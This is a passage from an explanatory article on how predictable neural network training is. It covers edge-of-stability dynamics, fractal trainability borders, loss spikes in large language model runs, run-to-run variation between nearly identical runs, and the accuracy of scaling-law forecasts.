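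1 − (η · e · w_3)²

where e is the output minus the target. The same happens to the other pairs, so the swings make the weights more equal. More equal weights with the same product have a lower sharpness, and it can fall as far as 13.0, when all three are about 1.44. Once the sharpness is below 13.3, the swings die out.

A similar correction works in networks generally. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the middle of the valley, in the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

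∇Loss + x · S · u + ½ · x² · ∇S

where S is the sharpness, ∇S is its gradient, and all three quantities describe the middle of the valley. The second term changes sign whenever the weights cross the valley, so its effect largely cancels over time. The third contains x², which is positive on both sides, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. The wider the swings, the stronger this push. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, and progressive sharpening takes over again. A description of the loss that includes only its slope and curvature misses this, because the third term comes from the rate at which the curvature itself changes.

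The individual swings are hard to predict. With several directions at the limit, they affect one another and are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore calculated only the averaged path, which they call the central flow. With one direction at the limit, it is

dθ/dt = −η · (∇Loss + ½ · σ² · ∇S)

Here σ² is the average of x². Its value follows from the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. The push towards lower sharpness must exactly balance progressive sharpening, which gives

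σ² = −2 · (∇S · ∇Loss) / |∇S|²

Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient descent with extremely small steps.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six small architectures, including a transformer. The real weights and the network's outputs generally stayed close to those calculated from the flow, which also predicted the average size of the swings and the smoothed loss. Averaging out the swings can therefore make the weights and outputs predictable, as well as the loss. However, calculating the flow is so slow that it is feasible only for small networks, so it explains training but isn't a faster way to get the result.

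The central flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with abrupt bends, such as ReLU networks. Its derivation is not rigorous, and it doesn't yet cover random batches. The newer *Edge Flow* (2026) tracks the size of the swings with a separate equation, so it reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then settles, whereas the central flow holds it at 2/η. *Rod Flow* (2026) describes another continuous model of the same regime. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (November 2026) reported versions that follow Adam from before the transition to the edge.

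### A fractal border between success and failure

For a simple valley, one number separates the learning rates that work from those that fail. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, looked for the equivalent border in a small neural network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and one output. The two layers of weights had separate learning rates. Each picture used different colours to show which runs converged and which diverged on a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 combinations of these rates, with the starting weights and data held fixed.

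The border between the colours was fractal, meaning that it kept revealing new detail, even when magnified more than ten billion times. Near the border, two learning rates that agree to ten digits can therefore lead to opposite results. Sohl-Dickstein also found fractal borders in networks with ReLUs, in networks with no nonlinear function, and when training on random batches or a single example.

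The border is not fractal where the first layer's learning rate is close to zero. Only the output layer trains there, so the problem is linear regression, which has an exact solution. The experiments also showed no fractal structure away from the border. But the best settings are typically close to the border, so someone searching for the fastest stable learning rate may well run into this sensitivity.

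*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) extended the experiment to a transformer with two layers and 95,973 weights, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare. One learning rate applied to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and another applied to the rest. The border between learning rates that succeeded and those that failed had similar detail at every scale tested, down to differences of 10^−11. Its estimated dimension was between 1.54 and 1.98, where a smooth line has dimension 1 and a border that fills an area has dimension 2. But a run counted as a failure if its final loss was above 40% of its initial loss, so the failures could include runs that didn't blow up.

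A fractal border doesn't even require a network. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, applied gradient descent to a single number x with the loss

x² + ε · cos(2πx/λ)

This is a valley with ripples of height ε and spacing λ. A slightly different learning rate takes x to a slightly different place, but the ripples can make the slope there, and every later step, very different. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the border had a dimension of 0.996, close to the maximum of 1 for points on a line. The border became fractal when ε/λ² exceeded about 0.05, the value at which parts of the loss first curve downwards. For ripples spaced 1 apart, this happens at a height just above 0.05.

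These results show that training can be extremely sensitive to its settings even without great depth. Liu's example has no layers, and Sohl-Dickstein's networks have just two layers of weights. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also reproduced the edge of stability with a simple function designed for the purpose. This sensitivity depends on steps that are large relative to the curvature and on curvature that changes from place to place. Multiplying layers together is one way to make the curvature change, and extra depth can also cause exploding gradients, but a shallow network can be just as hard to predict near the border.

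### Loss spikes in large training runs

Developers of large language models face a related problem. The loss can fall smoothly for weeks and then jump within a few steps. Some of these loss spikes disappear on their own, but others ruin the model unless engineers return to an earlier saved copy, called a checkpoint.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, gives unusually full training records. The largest model has 375 billion weights and trained for 450,000 steps in two phases. The developers counted a spike when the loss exceeded its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. In the first phase, they found 83 spikes in the run that led to the final model and another 184 in stretches of training that they discarded after going back to a checkpoint. Half of the 83 lasted four steps or fewer. Over both phases, the developers went back beyond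 the latest checkpoint 40 times, by as many as 4,217 steps.

The spikes came with little warning. An unusually large gradient made a spike more likely only within the next ten steps, and the spike may already have begun when the gradient appeared. But some spikes were repeatable. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers restarted from step 199,500 ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. Training passed this point only after they returned to step 196,000. This suggests that the model was already close to instability at step 199,500, although its loss looked normal.

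Model size alone doesn't explain how often spikes occur. The model with 7 billion weights needed 3.9 such returns per 100,000 steps, and the one with 32 billion needed about 1.2. The learning rate seems to matter more for when spikes happen. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model whose learning rate fell gradually, and most of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* reports spikes throughout the runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, and far fewer in later training at a lower rate.

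One proposed explanation for spikes is that Adam's steps become too large for stable training. When gradients stay small for a while, the running average that Adam divides by shrinks, so the steps grow even though the learning rate setting hasn't changed. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) tracked this average in an eight-layer transformer. It shrank before each of seven spikes, and each spike coincided with a sustained period in which the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's step sizes, was above 2/η. Lowering β_2, which makes the average respond faster to new gradients, reduced the spikes. The random choice of batches still made it hard to predict exactly when one would occur.

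Another proposed cause is rounding in the output layer. This layer gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adam's separate step sizes can make all the logits drift upwards or downwards together. In exact arithmetic, this drift would not affect the probabilities. But training commonly uses a 16-bit number format in which values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so smaller differences between logits of that size are lost.

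Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that this rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before a "time-bomb spike", a failure in which a run looks normal for most of training, then gets steadily worse and doesn't recover. Lower precision in the output layer made the failure come sooner, and higher precision prevented it. Training that layer with SGD and momentum instead of AdamW also prevented it, because this stops the drift. The evidence that rounding matters is strong, since changing the precision changed the result, but the models had at most 1.4 billion weights and were trained at deliberately high learning rates.

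Several recent large models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small part of the network, the router, sends each token to only a few of many groups of weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger model has 1.6 trillion weights, traced spikes to extreme values in these layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Returning to a checkpoint helped only temporarily. *DeepSeek-V4* therefore limited the size of certain values and, when a spike occurred, temporarily used slightly older weights to choose the routes, so that the router and the rest of the network did not react immediately to each other's latest changes. Both measures kept training stable, but the paper leaves open the question of why they work. *InfiX-V1* (2026) also began to limit extreme values after spikes appeared. It traced most of its spikes to such values and to low precision, which can change the router's choice when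 two scores are close.

Unusual training data can also set off a spike, but removing the data does not necessarily solve the problem. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the Ling team improved training by skipping any update that caused a spike and returning its data to the pool for later. When Chen and colleagues skipped such batches and restored the optimizer's earlier state, they only postponed the next spike. Skipping an update may avoid the immediate damage but leave the weights just as vulnerable, which would explain both results. Skipping is also not always necessary. *BioMatrix* (2026), which presents a model for biological sequences and text, let every spike pass and found no meaningful harm when testing checkpoints from before and after.

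Depth seems to make spikes more likely. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports no spikes in chemistry models with fewer than ten layers, and an apparent increase in spikes with depth beyond that. A much lower learning rate prevented them, but training was slower and ended at a higher loss. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports pre-training a large language model without any spikes, and attributes this to small initial weights and a form of normalization that accounts for the number of layers.

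## Why nearly identical training runs end in different networks

Near the limit of stable training, a tiny change in the learning rate can determine whether a run succeeds or fails. Even when every run succeeds, tiny changes can affect which network a run produces.

Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, showed that starting weights can affect how a training run ends. Their network had two inputs, two hidden units, one output and nine weights. It had to learn exclusive-or, where the correct output is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Few runs failed when the starting weights were at most 0.5 in size. When the upper limit on their size was between 2 and 4, the share of failed runs ranged from 5% to 50%.

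To see what decided the outcome, they trained a network from each of 40,000 starting points, varying two starting weights over a fine grid and keeping the other seven fixed. The border between runs that learned the task within the time allowed and runs that did not was ragged, and magnifying it revealed more detail. They then taught the network a simpler function, "or", and found 37 different patterns of signs among the nine weights of the resulting networks. In one area where training had not finished, several patterns still appeared side by side when neighbouring starting points differed by only 0.000016 in a weight.

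Kolen and Pollack attributed the different outcomes to the number of solutions, the finite size of the steps and the nonlinearity of the update rule. A network has many equivalent solutions, such as those that differ only in the order of the hidden units. They compared a training run to a particle moving among many attracting bodies, where the particle need not take a simple path to any of them. Their maps for exclusive-or used learning rates of about 3, so large steps may explain much of the maps' raggedness. They saw no problem for engineers, who can copy a good set of weights once they have one, but they urged scientists to publish their exact starting weights so that others could replicate the results.

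### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the same sensitivity in a 14-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 to about 90% accuracy. In each set of 100 runs, they varied some of the random choices and fixed the others. In a further set, they fixed all of them and changed only the last bit of one randomly chosen starting weight, which might change it from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

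| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

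Any one of these differences, however small, causes nearly as much disagreement between runs as all of them together. Fixing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, therefore makes the result hardly more repeatable.

Summers and Dinneen tracked the accuracy of one pair of runs. After one pass through the data, the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, their accuracies were nearly equal again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but a typical pair of such networks still disagreed on about one test image in ten.

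The pattern also appeared in a small language model, where changing one bit led to disagreement on 17.7% of predictions and varying all the random choices together led to disagreement on 17.4%. It was weaker on handwritten digits, an easier task, where changing one bit led to disagreement on 0.30% of test images, compared with 0.56% for varying all the random choices.

Graphics processors introduce changes of this size by default. They split a long sum among many processors working in parallel, and the partial results can arrive in a different order each time. As with the chatbot answers described earlier, a different order of addition changes the last digits. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Engineers can't control this variation with a seed and can only switch it off, which made the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested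 about 15% slower.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a standard way to compare the training speed of computer systems, lists further causes. Some software times several methods for the same calculation and keeps the fastest, which can differ between runs. When many machines share a training run, their contributions to the gradient can also arrive in a different order. The seed therefore determines the outcome only if the hardware and software also do exactly the same arithmetic every time. In one of the benchmark's tasks, learning to play Go, the time needed to reach the target quality varied considerably even between runs with the same seed.

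### The loss barrier between two copies

Disagreement on test images shows that two networks differ, but not whether training has brought their weights to different regions of weight space. To study this, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network for a while, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both to the end on the same data in the same order, using software that always rounds in the same way. When they left the copy unchanged, the two final networks were identical.

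Their main measure was the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are the final weights of the two networks, the barrier is the largest value of

Loss(α·θ + (1 − α)·θ′) − α·Loss(θ) − (1 − α)·Loss(θ′)

as α goes from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss of a network whose weights are a mixture of the two sets. The other terms subtract the loss one would expect from mixing the two final losses in the same proportion. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in one valley of the loss, and engineers can then average their weights and still have a working network. A high barrier means that training has taken them to separate valleys.

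Two networks can have an error barrier between them even if they compute the same function. In the small network for |x|, the two hidden units have incoming weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the output the same. Halfway between these two versions, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every input. The average squared error on the inputs 1 and −1 is 0 for both versions and 1 at the halfway point.

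Kwok and colleagues began with a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Changing the copy before the first update by 0.01% of the size of the initial weights led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough, even though this change was far smaller than ordinary hardware rounding noise. The direction of the change made little difference at this stage, since random noise and the gradient from one extra batch of data both led to high barriers.

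The effect weakened quickly. The same changes led to much lower barriers when made after 0.5% of training, or 125 of 25,000 updates. Halfway through training, a change had to be about 10% of the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier.

In an earlier experiment, Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the random choices differ. The final accuracy varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. This need not conflict with the result from Kwok and colleagues, who made a single change, whereas Summers and Dinneen's runs went on receiving different random choices at every later step. Summers and Dinneen also measured variation in accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues measured the barrier between networks. A barrier of zero does not mean that two networks agree, because networks in the same valley can give different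 answers to individual inputs.

Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the copies had only learned the same units in a different order, as in the example of |x|. They used an algorithm to reorder one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, but this did not lower the barriers. A better algorithm might, but this one does lower barriers somewhat between networks that start from unrelated weights. Its failure here therefore suggests that the copies differ in more than the order of their units. The values in the copies' last hidden layers also differed more when the barrier was higher, which supports this conclusion.

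### Not the usual kind of chaos

The study's title refers to the idea that a butterfly flapping its wings could change the weather weeks later. In a simple chaotic system, a small gap grows by roughly the same factor at every step, like the gap between two inputs to the stacked tents. If one gap starts a thousand times as wide as another, it stays about a thousand times as wide until the wider gap fills the available space.

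Kwok and colleagues found that neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially over training. Both followed nearly the same curve whether the initial change was small or large. In one fine-tuning experiment, they took a network already trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes, and trained it and a copy further on CIFAR-10. Changing the copy's weights by 0.001% at the start left the two networks' weights 39.4 apart at the end, and a change a thousand times as large left them 40.4 apart. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases, so the networks had moved well apart but were still in the same valley.

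The final distance therefore gives little indication of how large the first disturbance was. Distance and barrier rose together in the networks trained from scratch on photographs, but showed little or no relation in most of the fine-tuned language models. Kwok and colleagues do not establish what mechanism sets the rate at which runs separate.

### More pre-training, less stability

Fine-tuning is usually more stable than training from random weights, and in the experiments on CIFAR, longer pre-training made it more stable still. Language models did not always follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early transformer language model, with 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training updates. In two of the five tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. In one of those two, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question,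 longer pre-training raised the accuracy after fine-tuning from 84% to 91% but made the final weights less repeatable.

The same thing happened when the researchers fine-tuned OLMo, a newer model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They suspect that long pre-training fits a model so closely to its original data that small changes disturb it more easily, but they did not test this. Good performance does not guarantee that a heavily trained model will be stable during fine-tuning.

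### How much of this comes from depth

Kwok and colleagues compared their 20-layer network with one that had 8 layers and about as many weights. The shallower network was the most stable of the variants they tried, but it was also wider, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of depth and width. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start also improved stability, and combining the two helped further. Even then, a change made before the first update led to a barrier. The study's main text and appendix report opposite effects for batch size and weight decay.

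Summers and Dinneen varied width on its own, from one eighth to eight times normal in their 14-layer network, and changed one bit in each version. Disagreement fell from 38.0% in the narrowest network to 3.8% in the widest, so width alone could account for the greater stability of the 8-layer network.

They also applied the one-bit test to networks of different depths on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
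|---|---|
| Linear model | 0% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | 23.4% |
| Residual network, 6 layers | 19.8% |
| Residual network, 10 layers | 13.5% |
| Residual network, 14 layers | 10.6% |
| Residual network, 18 layers | 4.7% |

The table shows that training can be sensitive to a one-bit change even when the network isn't deep. The usual classification loss of a linear model has no separate valleys, so training from slightly different weights leads to the same solution. Adding one hidden layer removes this guarantee. Adding more layers did not increase the disagreement further, and among the residual networks the disagreement fell. This doesn't prove that depth makes training more stable, because larger networks are also more accurate, which leaves them fewer images to disagree on.

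Changing the optimizer, the learning rate or the length of training did not remove the sensitivity in these experiments, but averaging the answers of several networks reduced its effects. Two averages, each over 20 networks, disagreed on 2.0% of images, compared with 10.7% for two single networks. Another method, which takes less computation, saves copies of a network at five points in one training run and averages their answers. This reduced disagreement to 6.1%.

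### Riddled basins

Although a single bit can change the outcome of training, Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* that using more digits would hardly make the outcome easier to predict. Their argument concerns an outcome's basin, which is the set of all starting weights from which training reaches that outcome. Most basins have a solid interior, where a small enough change to the starting weights makes no difference. In a riddled basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome.

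To measure this, they chose pairs of starting points separated by small random changes of size ε, and counted the fraction f(ε) of pairs that reached different outcomes. For small ε, this fraction follows

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The power φ is the uncertainty exponent. It determines how much more precisely one must know the starting weights to halve the fraction of pairs with different outcomes:

| Uncertainty exponent | Required improvement in precision |
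|---|---|
| 1 (a smooth border) | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0.0126 | about 8 × 10^23 times |

Ly and Gong measured the last value, 0.0126, in a network with only four weights. With this exponent, each further correct digit reduces the uncertainty by about 3%. The network has two hidden units and computes

f(x) = ½ · [a_1 · tanh(√2 · w_1 · x) + a_2 · tanh(√2 · w_2 · x)]

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. They trained it on eight random data points with a learning rate of 2.5, using all the data at every step.

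If the two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical. If they are mirror images, with both weights of one unit the negatives of the other's, they remain mirror images. Most runs move towards one of these two states, and some diverge. The steps are so large that the weights keep moving chaotically even when the units are identical. On average, a small difference between the units shrinks by at least 6% per step, which draws the run towards the identical state. But the difference can grow for a while, as it did in 25.3% of stretches of 32 steps and 0.8% of stretches of 512 steps. A run that is close to one state can therefore leave for another, and the starting points from which this happens are scattered among those that lead to the first state.

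This explains how riddling can arise, but the two main outcomes, identical units and mirror-image units, can produce networks that behave the same way. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of both weights of a unit leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. Every network with mirror-image units therefore has a counterpart with identical units that gives the same output for every input. Someone who can't predict which of these two states training will reach may still be able to predict what the network does. Divergence is the exception, because it leaves the network useless.

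Riddling also depended on the learning rate. Ly and Gong found none at a rate of 0.1, a mixture of riddled and solid regions at 1, and full riddling at 2.5 and 2.7. The network had only one hidden layer, so the high learning rate mattered more here than depth.

In their larger experiment, Ly and Gong used a 12-layer version of VGG, a standard image network, reduced to 12,036 weights and built with tanh units instead of the more common ReLU. They trained it on handwritten digits after deliberately mislabeling half of the training images. Training drives the weights of some units in the last hidden layer of such a network almost to zero, and they defined a run's outcome by which units vanished. A map of starting points contained 1,772 different outcomes, mixed together like noise. Around one starting point, the uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude of ε. They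 obtained the same value on an ordinary processor with fully repeatable arithmetic, so rounding differences between runs cannot be the cause.

When Ly and Gong flipped one bit of a starting network, 60.7% of the altered copies ended with one particular set of vanished units and the rest ended with others. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that the smallest possible change has about as much effect as a large one. It is weaker evidence that the networks behave differently, because two networks can lose different units and still recognise digits equally well. Apart from runs in which all the weights shrank to zero, the networks on the map had an average test accuracy of 97.6%, with a spread of about 0.5 points. The settings also limit how far the results apply to other networks, because Ly and Gong used incorrect labels partly to make units vanish faster, and tanh partly to make the outcomes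 easier to identify.

They also claim that the outcome of training is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can predict it correctly for all starting weights, even if the algorithm is allowed to fail on a set of starting weights that has probability zero. They compare this to the halting problem, in which the task is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. It has been proved that no program can do this for every program. They illustrate their claim with a run of the four-weight network that moved chaotically for about 94,000 steps and then suddenly diverged.

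The claim applies to an ideal system with infinitely precise weights and unlimited time. A real run stores each weight with a fixed number of digits and stops after a fixed number of updates, so its result can always be found by completing the run. Ly and Gong assigned outcomes after 30 passes through the data and expected the map to change with further training. They did not prove that their 12-layer network meets the mathematical conditions for riddling, which is too hard to check directly, but inferred it from other studies and the map's appearance. Their practical conclusion is more convincing. Near a starting point like the one they tested, knowing that point to more digits would not help predict which units will vanish, and there is no known way to find out without training the network.

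### Different networks of equal quality

Despite this sensitivity, lucky seeds barely improved the networks in the 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs described earlier. Jordan tested this by splitting the test images into two halves. The best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

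Measuring accuracy on a limited set of images exaggerates the differences between networks. Jordan estimated how much accuracy would vary on unlimited similar images, and found a standard deviation of 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 on the actual test set. The estimate for ImageNet was almost the same, at 0.034. So the networks make different mistakes but are almost equally accurate.

Even the variation on the test set can be predictable. For a problem with two classes, Jordan proved that if the pooled networks are well calibrated and the networks hardly differ in true accuracy, the variance of the test error is about

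error rate / (2 × number of test examples)

With an error rate of 4% and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is √(0.04/20,000), or 0.14 percentage points. Jordan divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups in every possible way, which made 511 two-class problems, and the formula closely matched the measurements on them. So for a given number of examples, the error rate is enough to calculate how much accuracy will vary between runs.

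Ly and Gong conjecture that improving performance makes training less reproducible, because riddling appeared in their 12-layer network at the learning rate that worked best. In Jordan's experiments, the best learning rate also gave the smallest variation in accuracy between runs. Doubling it lowered the average accuracy and raised the estimated variance in true accuracy about fivefold. Both results can hold, because networks with very different weights can be equally accurate. The trade-off, if there is one, does not seem to make accuracy less reproducible.

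Some nearly identical training runs do produce networks of unequal quality. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model but 2.08 points for the larger one, so the larger model's runs differed in quality. Networks trained for only 4 passes through CIFAR-10, instead of 64, also differed in quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points.

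Unfamiliar inputs are another exception. When networks trained on ImageNet photographs were tested on sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard deviation of their accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. With that much variation, a set of 50 networks will on average contain two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point, although their accuracy on photographs is nearly the same. Jordan could not explain the increase. A likely reason is that the training data constrain the networks' answers on similar photographs more than on sketches, so small differences between runs affect the sketch results more.

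### Fifty language models

The fifty language models that van der Wal and colleagues trained were also consistent in accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers. Agreement fell from a kappa of about 0.7 near update 1,000 to about 0.5 as the models improved. The researchers suspect that the models began by choosing the same wrong default answers. Each model's answers then moved steadily closer to its own final ones, so the models settled on different answers rather than remaining undecided.

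The models' internal development was much more regular. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal values. This information became readable at similar times in every run, mostly between updates 1,000 and 10,000. Small models also developed in much the same way as larger ones.

The two runs with loss spikes, both at the largest model size, ended with unusually low accuracy on some tests. The researchers summarized the weights at each checkpoint with a few statistics, such as their average size and spread, and sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs went through the states in a fixed order. The two bad runs left one state too early and later returned to an earlier one. They began to deviate long before their test scores fell.

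This suggests that a developer could detect a failing run by watching its weights. But the method could not reliably predict a run's final accuracy until it had data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates, so stopping a bad run at that point would save little training. States defined on smaller models could also be used to identify the two bad runs in the largest ones, which is promising, but two failures among ten runs are weak evidence for a forecasting method. The seed in these experiments changed both the initial weights and the data order, so it is unclear which caused the failures.

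Of the four things to predict, small changes affect the final loss least. In Summers and Dinneen's 14-layer network, the test loss was about 0.35, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.007. The final weights are the hardest to predict, because an unknown last digit in one starting weight can send training to a different solution. The learned function is partly predictable. On familiar kinds of input, its accuracy and the rate at which two versions of it disagree vary little, but its answers on unfamiliar inputs vary more. For a single new input, one can predict the answer without knowing the weights if nearly all runs agree on it, but if the runs are split, as they were on image 776, one can only give the odds.

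## Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Changing the random seed hardly affects a network's final loss. Developers can often forecast, before a large run begins, how much a larger network and more data will change the loss. This is the strongest evidence that bigger networks can be more predictable than small ones. But the loss is an average over a great deal of text, so forecasting it isn't enough to predict what the model will be able to do.

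### Extending a scaling law

A language model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the size of the training run. A common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. For a transformer, C is about 6 times the number of weights each token uses times the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the run became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers find E, A and α by fitting the formula to smaller runs.

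Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, give the formula that Microsoft fitted for MAI-Base-2, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which each token uses 80 billion:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 · (C/10^22)^(−0.177)

The model trained on 50 trillion tokens, so C is about 6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^25. This is 2,400 times 10^22, and 2,400^(−0.177) is 0.252. The predicted loss is therefore 0.696 + 0.428 × 0.252, or 0.804.

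| Operations | Part of the loss that more computation can remove | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.428 | 1.124 |
| 10^23 | 0.285 | 0.981 |
| 10^24 | 0.189 | 0.885 |
| 10^25 | 0.126 | 0.822 |
| 2.4 × 10^25 | 0.108 | 0.804 |

Ten times as much computation removes a third of the part that can still fall. Halving that part takes about 50 times as much.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Developers get the points for such a fit from a ladder, a series of models of increasing size that share one design. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a ladder of models with 12 to 78 layers. The number of layers determines a model's other dimensions, including its width, so depth and width grow in proportion. The developers test a proposed change at several sizes before adopting it, because improvements seen in small models often shrink in large ones.

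MAI-Base-2, with 102 layers, is the largest model in a later ladder. Bu and colleagues forecast its whole loss curve from five models with 18 to 42 layers, Microsoft's formula for the final loss, and the first three of MAI-Base-2's own 95 checkpoints. Training MAI-Base-2 took about 130 times as much computation as training the largest of the five. The forecast was off by 0.34% on average over the other 92 checkpoints and came within 0.3% of the final loss. This is a weaker test than a real prediction because they made the forecast after the run had ended and used its early checkpoints.

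The Marin project develops language models in the open. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public description of one of these models, reports that the team registered a forecast of the final loss before its largest run, a model with 25 billion weights. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss and needed 300 times less computation than the run itself.

The path to the final loss is regular too. If x is the fraction of training completed and T the total number of updates, Bu and colleagues find that

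(L(xT) − L_0) / (L(T) − L_0) ≈ Φ(x)

where L_0 is a fitted constant and Φ is the same curve for every model size, once they leave out a short initial period. From models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion weights they forecast the curve of a model with 7 billion to within 0.5% throughout. The curves still coincided when they varied the ratio of width to depth from 32 to 320, so within this range a deeper shape did not make the course of the loss harder to predict. The total size of the weights followed a similar law. A forecaster can therefore say something about the final weights, though only as an aggregate.

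This regularity depends on how the models are trained. Bu and colleagues recommend training every model on the same number of tokens per weight, raising and lowering the learning rate on the same schedule, and shrinking both the learning rate and the weight decay in proportion to 1/√T. The models must also be large enough, with at least 2 billion weights if they train on 20 tokens per weight.

A formula can also fit finished runs well and still forecast badly. The best-known scaling law, from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, has separate terms for the number of weights N and the number of tokens D:

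L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that this formula fits the original Chinchilla data well, including the largest runs. But when fitted only to the smaller runs, the formula predicted the larger ones poorly across a 50-fold gap in computation.

Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most of which start from the structure of the data. One of these, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, would make the smooth curve a sum of sudden steps. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, that a network acquires each skill all at once, and that it acquires the most useful ones first. If skill k reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/k², then the loss still to be removed after n skills is proportional to

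1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + … ≈ 1/n

Learning ten times as many skills leaves about a tenth of that loss. The total loss therefore follows a power law, and the individual steps are too small to see in it. Deep linear networks learn the components of a task one after another, which shows that gradient descent can produce such steps.

### Why a known loss does not give known abilities

If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the whole task with probability p^20.

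| p | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

As p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate rises from about 1% to 36%. Anyone who knew p could calculate this in advance, but a forecast of the general loss doesn't give p. If steps of this kind make up one token in ten thousand, the same improvement lowers the general loss by only 0.000017. An error of 0.2% in a loss of 0.8 is about a hundred times larger than that, so a forecast that accurate could still miss the change.

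The same difficulty affects a recent policy proposal. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that leading developers all report their models' log-perplexity, which is the loss on a set of test texts, and agree on limits they will not cross until safety monitoring catches up. On OpenAI's texts, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Developers can plan around such a limit because they can forecast the loss. But regulators could not tell from these scores alone how differently the two models perform, and they would need other tests to learn what a model can do at the limit.

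### The dispute over emergent abilities

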